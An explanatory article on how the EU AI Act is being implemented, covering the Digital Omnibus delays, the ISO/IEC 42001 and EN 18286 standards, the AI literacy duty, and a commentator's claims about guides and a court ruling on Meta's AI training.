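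A German court considered the legitimate interest argument in a case about Meta's plan to train AI on its European users' content. In April 2025 Tiulkanov told his Bluesky followers how to object, and wrote that the plan covered everything shared on Meta's platforms except private messages. That was too broad, because Meta had announced that it would use adults' public posts and comments, along with people's conversations with its AI assistant. On 23 May he reported that the court had given the training the "green light" on the basis of legitimate interest. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne had refused a consumer organisation's request for an urgent order to stop Meta. That ruling cannot be appealed, but it was based on a summary assessment and does not prevent a full lawsuit over the same training.

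## Preparing while standards and deadlines change

The AI Act applies in stages, and lawmakers postponed the largest stage six days before it was due to apply. The original dates in the table come from *Article 113* of the 2024 Act, and the current dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, the amending law that the European Union published on 24 July 2026.

| Rules | Original start | Start as of December 2026 |
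|---|---|---|
| Bans and AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but new bans on sexual images made without consent and on child sexual abuse material began on 2 December 2026 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

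The duty to tell people they are dealing with a chatbot began on 2 August 2026, as planned. Companies with image, audio, video or text generators already on the market got four more months, until 2 December, to start marking the output as artificial. The last row no longer includes machinery, because the Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the separate machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

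### From "no pause" to the Omnibus

On 4 July 2025, Tiulkanov shared on Bluesky a Commission spokesperson's statement that "there is no grace period, there is no pause". The spokesperson added that the deadlines were in a legal text. Tiulkanov made no comment, but he linked to the spokesperson's LinkedIn post, in which the spokesperson also mentioned that the Commission was preparing a "Digital Simplification Omnibus package" in response to concerns from industry.

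The assurance held for the next deadline, when the duties for general-purpose models began four weeks later, but not for high-risk systems. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) reported in *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 in 'digital Omnibus' proposal* that the Commission had proposed on 19 November 2025 to delay those rules until 2027. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli noted the Commission's two main reasons: member states had been slow to designate authorities and assessment bodies, and harmonised standards were missing. Caroli found it odd to assume that a law would not work, and to simplify it, while it applied only in part.

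Three days after the proposal, Tiulkanov joked that the Omnibus had become a "Digital Duobus", because the Commission had put the AI Act amendments in a separate proposal from the changes to other digital laws. He explained that the split was meant to fast-track the AI Act amendments. The high-risk duties would start on 2 August 2026 unless the amendments were in force by then.

Lawmakers finished just in time. The European Parliament's record (2026) shows a first set of amendments on 26 March and the final vote on 16 June. In between, negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, according to *EU AI Omnibus*, a note for IT teams. The Council approved the law on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, and it entered into force on 27 July.

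The spokesperson described the law correctly in July 2025, but the statement was a poor forecast. Parliament and Council can amend legal deadlines, and they did so after the Commission proposed a package it was already working on at the time. Someone who planned around the post would have got recruitment software ready earlier than necessary, which costs money but breaks no law. Expecting a general pause would have meant missing the start of the rules for general-purpose models. In 2026, National Law Review still warned against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause.

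The delay also changes which products the high-risk rules will cover. The rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. According to a recital in the Omnibus, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt further units of the same type and model. A company that first sells its recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the unchanged product to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. While the law was still under negotiation, Soares (2026) warned in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that some of the most sensitive applications might stay outside it permanently.

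That worry is justified, but the exemption has limits. Software rarely stays the same for long, and a company loses the exemption if it makes a major redesign. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### ISO/IEC 42001 as a starting point

In a December 2024 interview with BABL AI, Tiulkanov discussed how to prepare for the Act without final standards. In its summary, BABL AI mentions "actionable advice" and names ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework to use. It doesn't explain the advice, so readers have to judge its merits from the standard itself.

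ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in December 2023, for managing AI within an organisation. An organisation that follows it adopts an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and has its management review the results. It also selects controls that suit its risks from a list in an annex, which includes controls on data. An outside auditor can certify the management system. The certificate is evidence about how a company works, but a well-managed company can still sell recruitment software that ranks people badly.

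Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the standard is not referenced in the Official Journal. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the standard plays no part in the harmonisation work because, as the Commission's AI Office signalled in May 2024, it does not completely match the Act as adopted.

The mismatch is clearest with Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system and lists what it must contain. Britain's national standards body, BSI (2026), compared that list with ISO/IEC 42001 and found nothing in the standard on three items: a strategy for regulatory compliance (including conformity assessment), the reporting of serious incidents, and communication with authorities. It did find controls for data management, but an organisation may choose whether to apply them.

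Suppose the recruitment company discovers that its software has been marking down women who took parental leave. Such unlawful discrimination can be a serious incident under the Act, and the company must report serious incidents to the authorities. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may have a good process for investigating the fault but no process for reporting it.

Even so, starting with ISO/IEC 42001 in 2024 was reasonable. Waiting for the first harmonised standard would have meant waiting until October 2026. Companies that had already built an ISO/IEC 42001 management system can reuse much of the work, because the new European standard comes with a mapping between the Act's obligations and such a system, as BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) explains.

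Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the Omnibus made changes "more cosmetic than real" and mostly gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that lawmakers missed the chance to fix it. But the lack of real change is good news for a company that prepared early, because nearly everything it did for the 2026 deadline will still count in 2027.

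But such a company may not have needed the certificate. Article 17 has been public since 2024, and a small provider could have worked through its list directly for less money. Tiulkanov gained a professional interest in the standard in June 2025, when he announced that he had qualified as an ISO/IEC 42001 lead implementer, a credential for people who set up these systems.

### Progress on the European standards

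In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. Marcelin's briefing for the European Parliament, *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026), records that the two organisations missed this deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 only EN 18286, the quality management standard, had appeared in the Official Journal. The others, which concern the product itself, were still in development.

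EN 18286 took about four months from approval in June to publication in the Official Journal. If the remaining standards take as long, CEN and CENELEC must approve them by about the end of July 2027 for companies to rely on them on 2 December. Even then, companies would have no time to change their products in response. They can work from drafts in the meantime, but the final versions may differ.

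The high-risk rules will start on schedule even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers pass another amendment. The Commission had proposed starting the rules only after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Lawmakers removed that condition and chose what White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls a "fixed timeline".

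Some official help will also arrive late. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules begin, to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale. It must also create a simplified technical documentation form for smaller companies, but the Omnibus sets no deadline. A small provider that waits for the form may have very little time left to write its documentation.

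As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to its voluntary Code of Practice, which it presents as a comparable tool, although Marcelin notes that the Code brings no presumption of conformity.

The way the committees work may also change. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman called on the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026), as Corporate Europe Observatory had sought in its complaint. Most of the standards that raise questions of fairness are still unfinished.

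### What the AI literacy duty requires

Providers and deployers have had an AI literacy duty since February 2025, long before most of the Act applied to them. BABL AI's description of the December 2024 interview lists the "confusion" around this duty among the topics Tiulkanov discussed, but does not include how he resolved it.

The original wording of Article 4 could easily confuse people. It required companies to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff and others who operate AI systems for them. The duty covered every kind of AI system, from a chatbot that staff used to draft letters to a bank's credit-scoring system. But Article 4 did not define a sufficient level or prescribe any course, test or certificate. The Act's list of specific fines does not mention Article 4, which leaves penalties mostly to national law.

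Vague duties benefit people who sell training, including Tiulkanov. In an April 2025 post, he thanked followers for recognising his "efforts in advancing AI literacy" and linked to his course. Taking a course may well be a sensible way to comply with Article 4, but companies don't need a certificate to do so.

Under the Omnibus's new wording, companies must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but the article states that they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. They still have to consider what their staff already know, where the system will be used and whom it will affect. Lawmakers explained that the earlier, stricter duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones. They also tasked the Commission with publishing practical examples, and its advisory board of member states with recommending common objectives.

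The change is smaller than it looks because the old wording, "to their best extent", already did not require a guarantee. Under the old text, an authority might have argued that recruiters were not sufficiently literate if they had attended a course but could not interpret a ranking. Under the new text, it would have to argue that the employer chose unsuitable measures. A general lecture on how neural networks work might still be unsuitable if it did not cover the software the recruiters use.

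The softer wording does not let employers drop training altogether, because the Omnibus did not relax the separate requirement to have competent, trained people oversee high-risk systems such as recruitment software.

### Checking a guide against the law

Most people learn about these changes from guides. In *Navigating the EU AI Act*, Christakis, Pinto and Raj (2025) found enough tools and guides to justify a "meta-guide" to the leading ones.

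Tiulkanov's sharpest public criticism of such a guide came on 20 April 2025, when he called DLA Piper's "full of errors". He wrote on Bluesky that he was making the criticism public because the person who had posted the guide had deleted his "purely factual, non-personal comments" and because the guide had "allegedly" reached thousands of the firm's clients. Less than half an hour later, he reported that the original post and a repost containing his critique were also gone, and that he had saved everything.

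This is only Tiulkanov's account. He does not identify any specific errors in his Bluesky posts, and there is no known public reply from DLA Piper. The post's deletion does not show who was right, since a firm might take down a guide either because it is wrong or because the argument below it has become unpleasant. The dispute is therefore not evidence of the guide's quality.

Guides also become outdated when the law changes. Gunderson Dettmer's *Demystifying the EU AI Act* (2024) gave August 2026 as the start date for most obligations, which was correct until the Omnibus moved the date for the high-risk duties. Official summaries contain errors too. Marcelin's briefing dates the adoption of the Omnibus to 29 May 2026, before either Parliament or the Council had held its final vote.

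On 23 July 2026, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) announced the British edition of EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". Readers can check claims like this in a few minutes, starting with EUR-Lex, the EU's free legal database. It has a consolidated version of the Act, dated 27 July 2026, that includes the Omnibus changes. Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows what each change replaced. Consolidated versions are only for convenience, so readers should confirm any important wording in the Official Journal.

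Under Article 40, the presumption of conformity depends on a reference in the Official Journal. Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 supplied that reference and was published on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. BSI's claim was therefore almost three months early. It is still too broad, because EN 18286 covers only quality management and gives no presumption about, for example, the accuracy of recruitment software.
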